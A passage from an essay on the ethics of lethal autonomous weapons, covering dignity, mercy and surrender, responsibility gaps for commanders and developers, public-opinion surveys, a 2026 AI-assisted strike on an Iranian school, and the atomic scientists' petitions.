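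The people under attack might disagree with him. If the machine killed 20% fewer, 10,000 of the 50,000 would survive, and they would have good reason to care more about being alive than about who made the decision. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Sharkey (2018) notes that several philosophers and lawyers, including Dieter Birnbacher and Ariadna Pop, have criticised the reliance on dignity in this debate.

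### Acting for moral reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that a machine can hit the right target and still do something morally defective. They imagine a racist who longs to murder members of a certain ethnic group. When an army made up mostly of that group invades his country, he enlists and kills many of its soldiers. He follows every rule of war, so the results are the same as if a decent soldier had done it, but most people would still prefer to send the decent soldier. Their argument runs as follows:

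1. Killing in war should be done for the right reasons, such as protecting the people under attack.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. So a machine's decision to kill lacks something that it ought to have.

One moral objection is that a machine is less like a racist than like a sociopath, who feels no hatred but is also unmoved by the harm he does. On this view, the defect is a reason against using such weapons, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

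One reply is that the people who send the weapon supply the reason. Bellaby (2021) argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that an autonomous weapon remains an object of its operator's will, however complex its learning, because it can act only within the limits people have given it. If so, the commander who releases the swarm in Case B to stop an invasion has acted for a good reason, and the swarm needs none of its own. Bellaby still opposes such weapons because the commander can't control or reasonably predict the individual attacks. A machine that could reflect on its instructions might have reasons of its own, but it might also reject them, which would make it useless as a weapon.

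In Case D, it is harder to find a person who had the reason for launching. The leaders who granted the authority believed that the machine would launch only if this meant fewer deaths, but they had no view on whether that was true on the day it launched. They also chose the standard the machine applied. Bellaby points out that programmers have to pick an ethical theory, and that the instructions differ depending on the theory. A rule to launch whenever this lowers the number of deaths is consequentialist and conflicts with Anscombe's view, and the machine cannot come to doubt that choice as a leader might on the night of the launch.

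Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known computer system could draw insight from contradictory perspectives. Language models can now argue both sides of a moral question, so that claim needs at least some qualification. But producing an argument is different from acting because of it, and Touchent's results don't prove that the moral language in some answers caused their restraint.

This objection concerns the quality of the decision, so it doesn't grow stronger with each additional death. Case D involves one decision made without a moral reason, while Case B may involve thousands of such decisions. If the objection can be outweighed, it is easier to outweigh when more lives are at stake.

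### Mercy and surrender

While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a legitimate target, but Orwell didn't fire because at that moment he saw him as a fellow creature, whereas a drone that correctly identified him as an enemy soldier would have attacked.

The mercy objection is partly about pity of this kind, which no rule requires, and partly about surrender, which soldiers are legally required to respect. It holds that some people in a war should be spared although they look like targets, and that a machine may fail to recognise them or may attack them anyway, so they will die where a human would have let them live. Unlike the other two objections, it assumes a difference in outcome. If a machine spared exactly the same people as a human, the only remaining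 complaint would be that it felt no mercy, which would matter little to the people it spared.

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Sparrow concluded that a weapon that can't reliably recognise surrender may still be acceptable if little time passes between launch and impact, since a shell in flight can't be called back if its targets surrender either. Weapons that operate for long periods are much harder to defend.

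The swarm in Case B is such a weapon. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloths at an American drone that was helping a battleship aim its guns, and the sailors watching the video understood that they were surrendering. Nobody would be watching the swarm. It could be programmed to spare anyone who drops a rifle, but then soldiers could drop their rifles, wait for the drones to pass and pick them up again. Human troops prevent this by taking prisoners, which small flying drones can't do.

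Poor recognition of surrender could also prolong the war the weapon was meant to end, by giving soldiers a reason to keep fighting. Suppose a soldier has a 50% chance of surviving if he stays hidden and keeps fighting, and a 90% chance if he surrenders to people. He has good reason to surrender. But if he faces a swarm that recognises surrender only 40% of the time, he is safer fighting on.

In Case D, only a government can surrender, and its message may be ambiguous. Japan's offer of August 10, 1945 accepted the Allied terms on the understanding that they didn't reduce the emperor's authority. American officials had to decide whether this was a surrender, a refusal or an opening for talks. A machine that counted only unconditional acceptance would have treated the offer as a refusal.

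A higher death toll strengthens this objection more than it strengthens the others. If there is a 1% chance that a human would rightly call off a strike that would kill 50,000 people, leaving the decision to a human saves 500 lives on average. But a leader might also hold back from a strike that would have saved many more lives, and that mercy would not help the people who died as the war continued.

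### Whether machines could fight more ethically

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it could wait to see whether a man approaching a checkpoint is armed, while a frightened soldier might shoot. It also wouldn't take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin cites a 2006 US military survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or unnecessarily damaging their property.

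In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks planned attacks against the laws of war and the commander's orders and blocks any that would violate either. If such machines killed fewer civilians, a state that refused to use them would have to explain why keeping the decision human was worth the additional deaths. Strawser's *Moral Predators* (2010) adds that a commander shouldn't expose soldiers to deadly risk without a good reason. However, Strawser was defending remotely piloted drones, which already keep the pilot safe while leaving the decision to a human.

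Asaro doubts that programmers can turn the law into rules of this kind. For example, a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection from attack. To judge this, the Red Cross asks whether the act is likely to cause enough harm, whether it would do so directly, and whether the person means it to support one side against the other. A man carrying a crate towards a trench might meet all three tests or none. The swarm in Case B would face fewer such problems against an army in open country, with tanks and uniforms, than against an army in a city.

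*Crimes of Dispassion* objects that accounts of more humane machines are often too abstract and idealised. The paper's title points to a gap in Arkin's case, which focuses on crimes that soldiers commit out of fear or anger. Officials and soldiers have also committed mass killings calmly and under orders. A robot without emotions would not be reluctant to kill, so a government planning a massacre would no longer need to find people willing to carry it out. The ethical governor would help only if that government left it switched on.

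Much of the benefit that Arkin describes would remain if an officer also had to approve each attack. Suppose an officer would wrongly approve attacks on 5 of every 1,000 civilians who come into view, and the software on 3. If an attack goes ahead only when both approve it, at most 3 civilians in 1,000 can die by mistake, and fewer if the two make different mistakes. Requiring both approvals also makes the force attack more slowly and miss more real targets. Arkin's argument therefore strongly supports giving software a veto, but a state that also removes the officer has to show that the slower attacks would lead to more deaths than the officer's checks would prevent.

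Machines might also be better at deciding whether to fight. In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) suggests that an impartial AI system might notice peaceful alternatives that humans overlook and rarely start hostilities. He is replying to Heather Roff, who argued that autonomous weapons would embitter the enemy, make a settlement less likely and set off an arms race. Phillips answers that any great imbalance between two armies causes resentment.

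He is less sure about another traditional condition, that only a proper authority, such as a government, may take a society to war. If no human takes part in the decision, it is unclear whether any such authority has made it. Supporters of the machine in Case D could say that the leaders exercised their authority when they switched it on. But the leaders approved a rule, perhaps months earlier, and the citizens who would suffer the retaliation would have nobody to argue with when the rule was about to take effect.

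### The burden that remains

A leader may be right to order a terrible strike and still owe its victims regret, an apology or compensation. Philosophers call this a *moral remainder*, a term from Bernard Williams's *Ethical Consistency* (1965). When two moral demands conflict and a person rightly follows one, the other doesn't disappear. A moral remainder is different from blame, and so also from the responsibility gap, which arises when a machine does wrong and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

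A machine can't carry this burden, and people still carry it after handing the machine the decision. Williams later described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child. The driver will feel something that a bystander doesn't, and people would think less of him if he didn't. Leaders who release a swarm or give a machine the authority to launch are much more closely involved in the resulting deaths than the driver was in the child's, because they meant the weapon to kill.

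People who leave the decision to a machine may find the burden of killing easier to disown. Bellaby warns that complex learning systems seem to make their own decisions, which creates the illusion that their operators are shielded from responsibility. But some soldiers who kill, even lawfully, suffer for the rest of their lives, and a state should spare them this if it can do so without causing other harm.

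The burden can also restrain the next decision. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he didn't like killing "all those kids". The machine in Case D would have decided on a third bomb the same way as the first, by comparing forecast deaths. A consequentialist might prefer that consistency if the forecasts were good, but when they are unreliable, a leader's horror at the last strike is a useful safeguard against repeating it.

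Sagan and Valentino's survey suggests that higher death tolls don't reliably make people more restrained. This is because people don't feel 100,000 deaths as a thousand times worse than 100.

### What people think about machine decisions

Most people in recent surveys want a human to make the final decision to kill, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. Four American polls show this: *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation; *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF; a Fox News poll of voters during the Iran war; and a 2025 Gallup survey.

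| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2,200 adults | Should policy require a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI system can kill? | 73% yes, 12% no, 15% not sure |
| ITIF, 1,976 adults | Should a human always make the final decision before any use of lethal force? | 79% yes |
| Fox News, voters | Who should have the final say on a strike that could kill people? | 93% a human, 7% AI systems alone |
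| Gallup, adults | Should the United States develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? | 39% support, 48% oppose |

The Fox News answers add up to 100%, which leaves no share for people who weren't sure. About four in ten voters in the same poll were comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons. At least three in ten must therefore have been comfortable with these weapons while wanting a human to make the final decision. This suggests that many people don't take "autonomous" to mean that no human approves the attack. In Gallup's survey, support for developing the weapons rose to 53% in a scenario where other countries had already developed them.

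Public First, a British polling company, surveyed about 10,300 people in five countries online for Politico in February 2026. Kommersant's article *Politico* reports that 33% of Germans thought their government should allow AI systems that make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, even if those systems were less transparent. In Britain, France, the United States and Canada, 26% did. The share who wanted humans to decide ranged from 47% in Germany to 57% in Britain. Because the question combined machine decisions with a lack of transparency, the results can't show which of the two people might have disliked. acatech's *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026), a German survey of attitudes to technology, found that Germans accept AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker.

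*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a seven-point scale. In every country, the lowest-rated use was "an AI-controlled defense system" that destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention, though its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain (3.89). Ratings for a system that attacks first would probably have been lower.

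The survey also measured the dignity objection fairly directly, through respondents' agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed with this and two similar statements were less favourable to the autonomous system, but hardly differed from others in their support for military AI overall. The belief that AI benefits society in general was the best predictor of support, even for the autonomous system, and its association with the ratings was about four times as strong as that of the moral objection.

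In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz used two survey experiments to test how circumstances affect Americans' support for autonomous weapons. Support for developing the weapons was higher when other countries or armed groups were developing them, and support for using them was much higher when this would protect American troops.

Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested competing explanations for the opposition in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans. Attitudes depended strongly on whether people believed the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. The researchers found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more opposed. Many people who say a human must decide may therefore mean they don't yet trust the machine, and a better machine could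 change their answer. Asaro's objection would remain, but it might have fewer supporters than the polls suggest.

Public opinion can't settle whether the objections are right. Respondents in these surveys were also mostly asked to imagine their own side using the weapon, and none were asked whether they would accept a machine's decision if they lived in the city it might strike.

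## The responsibility of commanders and political leaders

Suppose an uncrewed military aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its software detected the surrender but calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many troops. A pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used a case like this to ask who should stand trial when a machine makes the decision, and concluded that nobody could fairly be tried.

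In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can't be responsible for a learning machine's actions if they can neither predict nor control them. Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) adds two conditions for such a gap. The harm must come from something that can make decisions, which excludes floods and landslides, and a person who did the same thing would have to be responsible for it.

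### Sparrow's case against the weapons

Sparrow starts from the claim that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. He writes that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them and nobody answers for it, and that their relatives are entitled to know who made the decision and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, because the rules of war would deter few people if prosecutors had nobody to charge.

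He then rules out the three candidates for responsibility. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they built it to make choices that they had not made themselves. The commander ordered the mission but not the bombing. The machine can't suffer, so it is hard to see how anyone could punish it. If nobody can be held responsible, it is wrong for the army to use the weapon.

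Critics have mostly accepted what Sparrow says about the machine. His starting claim is more doubtful if it is an absolute condition. Suppose human soldiers would unlawfully kill 100 civilians in a campaign, with a guilty soldier in every case, while machines would kill 10 with nobody to blame. Sparrow's condition favours the soldiers, but the 90 people who would survive if the army sent machines have good reason to disagree. He could answer that the number would soon rise above 10 if nobody risked punishment. That answer makes responsibility very important, but only as a way of protecting people, and other safeguards might protect them too.

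Sparrow thinks that the more a decision is the machine's own, the less anyone else can be responsible for it. He says that a missile that only steers itself towards a target raises no new moral question. He worries about machines that are independent enough to act outside their commander's control but not independent enough to bear responsibility themselves. Software that matches images of soldiers to examples, as the swarm in Case B might, is arguably much closer to the missile.

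### Control over a risk

Himmelreich disputes the claim that the commander lacks control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without that order. The commander of a patrolling drone doesn't control whether it bombs a particular column, because the same order could have led to a different result in slightly different conditions. But the commander does control whether the soldiers in that area risk being bombed by mistake, because they face that risk whenever the drone flies, and only then.

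Suppose 5,000 soldiers try to surrender to the swarm in Case B, and each has an independent 1% chance of being killed anyway. On average 50 will die, and the chance that none will die is far below one in a billion. The commander can't say in advance which soldiers will die, but could prevent all of these deaths by not releasing the swarm.

Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who have a real choice about using the weapon. He says that control only partly explains their responsibility, and he leaves aside what they knew or should have known. He also compares the drone to a soldier, since the US Army holds that "commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". The comparison only partly supports his claim, because a soldier who murders a prisoner is guilty along with the commander, whereas a drone can't share the guilt.

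### When releasing the weapon is itself the wrong

A drunk driver may have no control over the car by the time it hits someone, but is responsible because they chose to drive. Similarly, a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon near people it might wrongly kill has already done something wrong. On this view, the weapon's unpredictability, which Sparrow treats as an excuse, is the main reason to blame the commander.

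Sparrow objects that holding officers responsible would mean blaming them for decisions they did not control. The objection is fair when applied to a lieutenant whose superiors certified the weapon as safe and ordered its use, but much weaker when applied to a general who read the test results and could have refused.

There is still nobody to hold responsible when an army has tested a weapon thoroughly, the commander has good reason to trust it, and it then does something that nobody foresaw. But Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, and he objects only to weapons that *typically* leave no one responsible. Users soon learn to expect a failure that keeps happening. The first massacre of surrendering soldiers might be nobody's fault, but after several, any commander who releases the same weapon knows what it may do.

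The replies also leave a mismatch between the harm and the commander's guilt. A pilot who deliberately bombs 50 surrendering men is a murderer. If a commander's swarm kills them instead, the commander has taken an unjustifiable risk, which most people consider a lesser wrong. The philosopher John Danaher has called the unmet wish to punish someone in such cases a *retribution gap*. This gap is a reason for caution about these weapons, but it doesn't support the ban Sparrow wanted, because the commander is still responsible for a serious wrong.

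### What a court could convict a commander of

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lets the court try only people. Under Article 28, the rule of *command responsibility* makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known that the forces were committing crimes or about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have them prosecuted. Prosecutors have to prove more against civilian superiors, including most political leaders. These superiors must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

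The article applies when a subordinate has committed a crime. A drone can't commit one, so its commander may have no crime to answer for, although the article would still apply if human operators misused the drone. Convictions are hard to get even when the subordinates are human. In 2016 the ICC convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba for murders and rapes by his militia, but its appeals judges acquitted him two years later. They found that the trial judges had not properly assessed what he could have done from another country.

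A prosecutor could instead charge the commander directly with the killings. Unless the Statute provides otherwise, Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have interpreted that phrase as requiring near certainty, so recklessness, or knowingly taking a serious risk, is usually not enough.

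| What the commander of the swarm in Case B had in mind | Does it satisfy Article 30? |
|---|---|
| Wanted it to kill soldiers who surrendered | Yes |
| Knew that it could not recognise surrender and that many soldiers would surrender | Probably |
| Thought there was a 10% chance that it would fail to recognise surrender | Probably not |
| Never read the test results | No |

The 1% example is hard to place in this table. Each soldier would probably survive, but the commander can be almost certain that some will die wrongly. That sounds like knowledge of what will occur. But a general who sends 100,000 troops into a foreign country can also be almost certain that a few will commit murder, and people don't call the general a murderer for sending them.

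Other courts can punish recklessness. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, and American military law punishes some deaths caused by gross carelessness. But a state must be willing to prosecute its own officers. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members and prosecuted none. It concluded that they had not known the building was a hospital.

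### The strike on the school in Minab

Sparrow accepted that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the responsibility gap, at least for a time. American commanders say people made the final decisions in the 2026 campaign against Iran, but one of its first strikes killed more than a hundred children, and no one has yet publicly answered for it.

On the morning of February 28, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based partly on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The exact toll is uncertain. In March, Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put it at 175 or more. A local prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47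 girls among the dead pupils, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), though news reports often call it a girls' school.

YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. The mistake was therefore in choosing the building. The second missile struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first strike.

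The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in 2019. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) explains that the analyst's software was not connected to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the record.

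In February 2026, planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on their list. They entered the school into the Maven targeting software as a Guard facility, and the software listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing a target list had once taken hours, but with Maven much of the work took minutes.

Fewer people were available to catch the error. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a programme for protecting civilians. The Pentagon's teams for this work lost about 90% of their staff, and the team at Central Command, which ran the war, shrank from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

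### What AI had to do with it

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, according to the officials, though it isn't clear why. This is a form of the automation bias described earlier, in which people rely on software for a check it may not be making. Palantir denies that its software was at fault.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack the school. The strike therefore belongs with Case A. The wrong database entry could also have misled planners who used paper maps. AI probably left less time for someone to notice the error. It let a small staff quickly assemble a very long target list, which made it easier to start the war with 1,000 strikes in a day.

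Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg it has already caught some anomalies. Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes suggest the military could have had a better check before the war. They don't prove that anyone was negligent, since people often see how to prevent an accident only after it happens.

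### What remains disputed

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Iran school strike. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) notes that Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. But President Trump said in July that nobody might ever be able to say what happened. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reports that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Pentagon staff in October that they planned to withhold the inquiry's report until after the elections. *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (72news.ru, 2026), citing The Atlantic, reports that the government had still not stated the cause as of November 22.

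Accounts also differ on what the planners believed. The Pentagon officials blame an old label in a database. The UN mission found that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts may be true, but different people would be responsible for each error. Many staff could have overlooked an old label over the years, whereas a report of one commander's location would have reached particular officers shortly before the strike.

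The most serious dispute is about the degree of fault. The mission called the strike a war crime and concluded that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the White House spokeswoman dismissed the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, and said only Iran had committed war crimes. The mission's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", according to Outlook India's *UN Mission Finds ‘Reasonable Grounds’ To Believe US Forces Committed War Crimes*. A criminal court would need much stronger proof to convict.

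To convict someone of recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the same person knew of the risk and took it. According to the officials, the analyst knew about the building but did not order the strike, and whoever ordered it may never have seen the analyst's remark. This gap in responsibility comes from splitting the work among many people, and it could have occurred without AI.

Himmelreich's point about risk still applies to the commanders. Congress's auditors warned in 2020 that the targeting database had long-standing deficiencies. If even 1 in 500 of the first day's 1,000 targets had a badly outdated record, two of the strikes would have hit the wrong thing. Commanders could have reduced that number by ordering new images or striking fewer targets. Under American doctrine, they are responsible for the decision to strike, but *target vetting*, a further check of the intelligence,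 is optional. Central Command reportedly did vet targets before the war, so the final report will need to explain how the school remained on the target list.

The ICC is unlikely to hear the case because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. That leaves American military justice and American politics as the ways to hold commanders and political leaders responsible. In September, Representative Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that linked the strike to his cuts in civilian protection.

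### The state's own responsibility

A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty. International law attributes the acts of armed forces to their state, even when they exceed their orders, and the rule that applies determines whether the state is at fault. For example, an army must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The UN mission found that the United States failed to do this at Minab, and a court could reach the same conclusion without knowing which officer made the mistake. A government could not avoid responsibility by saying that an autonomous drone had picked the target, because its own forces released the drone.

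A state responsible for a violation must end it, ensure that it does not happen again and repair the harm. The mission urged the United States to do this and to compensate the victims in full, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). In a precedent from 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability, and never prosecuted anyone.

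Through state responsibility, families can therefore receive money and perhaps an explanation when there is nobody to convict. But taxpayers bear the cost, so state responsibility does less to deter the officials who made the decision. It also depends on the state's cooperation, because international courts generally can't hear a case against a state that hasn't accepted their authority.

### Leaders, commanders and operators

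A political leader, a commander and an operator make different choices, and each can do wrong even if the others do their jobs well.

| Case | Political leader | Commander | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: air campaign | Sets the aim, the deadline and the budget for checks | Decides how staff check targets, and orders the strikes | Approves each target |
| B: drone swarm | Allows the use of the swarm | Releases it and sets any limits on time and area | None |
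| D: weapons of mass destruction | Grants the authority and approves the rule for launching | Keeps the system running | None |

In Case A someone can always be held responsible, but it is easy to pick the wrong person. Suppose a commander gives ten officers eight hours to check 1,000 targets. An officer then has less than five minutes per target, and might read the file but could not order a new satellite image. An officer who approves a strike on a school because the file lists it as a naval base has probably done little wrong. The commander who set the pace is more to blame, and so is a minister who demanded that pace after cutting the staff who did the checking. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the officer's position a *moral crumple zone*, because the person absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

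In Case B the commander has no operator to share the blame with. Nobody can recall the swarm, so the commander has to prevent wrongful killings before releasing it, and can do so only then, by shrinking the area, waiting for civilians to leave or refusing to release it. A leader who bought the swarm without adequate tests, or who ordered its use over the commander's objections, shares the responsibility and may bear most of it.

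In Case D, the leaders order the destruction of a city, even though the machine decides on the day whether to launch. They intend to kill the inhabitants if a forecast reaches a certain value, and the machine only determines whether it has. If deliberately killing the inhabitants is a crime, the leaders aren't excused by the forecast, whether it was accurate or mistaken. A gap in responsibility could open only if the machine launched outside its rule because of a fault that nobody could have foreseen.

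Suppose that in Case D one government switches the machine on in 2030 and loses an election in 2032, and the machine launches in 2034. The new leaders could say that they never granted the authority, but they left it in place for two years and so share responsibility for the launch. They don't share it if their predecessors made the machine impossible to switch off, a step the commitment argument supports. The people most responsible might then be out of office, and if the enemy retaliated there might be no working court to try them.

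### How people assign blame

The public still seems to hold people responsible when an autonomous weapon fails. In a survey experiment reported in *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (James Igoe Walsh, 2015), participants held political and military leaders responsible for such failures, but they also blamed the people who had designed and programmed the weapon. Politicians may therefore be wrong to expect voters to blame only the machine.

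However, people judge a machine's choice differently from a soldier's. *AI in the Sky*, by Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz (2019), described a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone deciding whether to launch a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching would endanger a child, and cancelling would risk a terrorist attack. Among participants willing to judge the machines morally, more than 80% thought that whoever decided should launch. They blamed the human pilot less for launching than for cancelling, but blamed a machine about equally for either choice. The researchers suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, and so blame the pilot less for a strike that superiors have approved.

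When a person and a machine both make mistakes, the person may get more than a fair share of the blame. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about fatal accidents in cars controlled jointly by a human and a computer. Participants put more blame on whichever one made an error, but when both did, they blamed the computer less than the human. An officer in Case A who fails to correct Maven's mistake is in a similar position to the driver, though a military strike involves many more people than a car does.

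Leaders may also escape blame by letting a machine decide. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), participants could delegate a task that affected someone else to another person or to a machine. Those who chose a machine escaped punishment more easily when the result was bad. The punishments were small sums of money, and a massacre would draw far more attention. But if voters and judges react in the same way, a leader who expects a strike to go wrong has a selfish reason to let a machine order it.

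## The responsibility of developers

Sparrow excuses the programmers in his example partly because they may have warned the army about the weapon's limits. If an engineer tells a general that a drone can't recognise surrender and the general releases it anyway, most of the blame moves to the general. But the people who chose to build that drone and sell it to that army are still responsible for those choices.

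### Causing, foreseeing, intending and preventing

A developer can help cause a death, foresee it, intend it or be able to prevent it. The table compares Case A, in which an army adapts a general-purpose language model to sort intelligence, with Case B, the purpose-built swarm.

| Did the developer... | General-purpose model | Purpose-built swarm |
|---|---|---|
| help to cause the death? | Yes, but so did other software and the officers who approved the strike | Yes, once a commander released the swarm |
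| foresee it? | It knew that the model makes mistakes, but perhaps not what the army used it for | It knew the use and could measure the error rate |
| intend it? | Usually it intended no deaths | It intended to kill soldiers, but not those who surrender |
| have the power to prevent it? | Yes, by refusing to sell, limiting the use by contract or training the model to refuse | Yes, by refusing to build it, or by adding a recall signal and limits on time and area |

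Companies often justify selling to an army by pointing out that a rival would have supplied it anyway. Suppose a company's model would wrongly pick 10 of 1,000 targets and a rival's would wrongly pick 20. If the army is certain to buy the rival's model instead, refusing to sell leads to 10 more wrongful strikes, which is a real reason to sell. But if the army has only a 40% chance of getting the rival's model in time, and would otherwise leave those targets alone, refusing lowers the expected number of wrongful strikes from 10 to 8. Every company can also use the same excuse, so they might all sell a weapon they would have refused to sell if they had no rivals.

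The developer of a general-purpose system has a better excuse if it didn't know how the system would be used and couldn't have found out by asking. The maker of the swarm can't claim ignorance, because its engineers have the same test results as the commander and can be just as sure that some surrendering soldiers will die.

The swarm's maker intends to kill, but this alone doesn't make it more blameworthy, because soldiers fighting for an unjust aggressor are morally liable to be attacked. A company that writes the launch rule in Case D is much more blameworthy, because it shares the leaders' intention to kill a city's inhabitants under that rule and can't call those deaths a misuse of its product.

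### The atomic scientists

The physicists who built the atomic bomb could foresee its effects better than anyone, but they had little power over its use. Many had joined the American project because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, even after Germany surrendered.

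In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent a report to Stimson's office. They asked the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the Allied nations. They were mainly worried about an arms race after the war. They expected other countries to build bombs within years, and thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control the weapons. They didn't rule out using the bomb if Japan still refused to surrender after a demonstration, provided the Allies and the American public approved.

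Franck and his colleagues also explained why they were giving political advice. They wrote that scientists could once disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, but that the dangers of nuclear power were too great for them to keep doing so.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then wrote a petition to Truman on more directly moral grounds. He and 69 others signed the final version on July 17. They asked the president not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed peace terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to consider the moral responsibilities involved, including the precedent the first country to use the bomb would set.

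Oppenheimer and the three other physicists on Stimson's panel had already rejected a demonstration. They wrote in the same report that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised. Szilard tried to circulate his petition at Los Alamos, where Edward Teller worked. Teller later recalled that when he asked Oppenheimer about it, Oppenheimer replied that scientists should not use their prestige to influence such decisions. Teller wrote to Szilard that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls".

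Oppenheimer had a point, because the scientists in Chicago hadn't seen the decoded Japanese messages or the invasion plans. But his panel disclaimed special competence and endorsed military use in the same report. The scientists were also the best judges available on some questions. Franck's committee warned that secrecy would not protect the American lead for long, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later.

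The scientists also disagreed. In a July poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory, 15% chose using the bomb in the most militarily effective way, and 46% chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Groves, the head of the project, kept the petition until August 1, and Truman apparently never saw it. The government owned the bombs by then, so the scientists could only make requests about their use, whereas an AI company that still owns its model can refuse to supply it.

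### Why courts rarely hold makers liable

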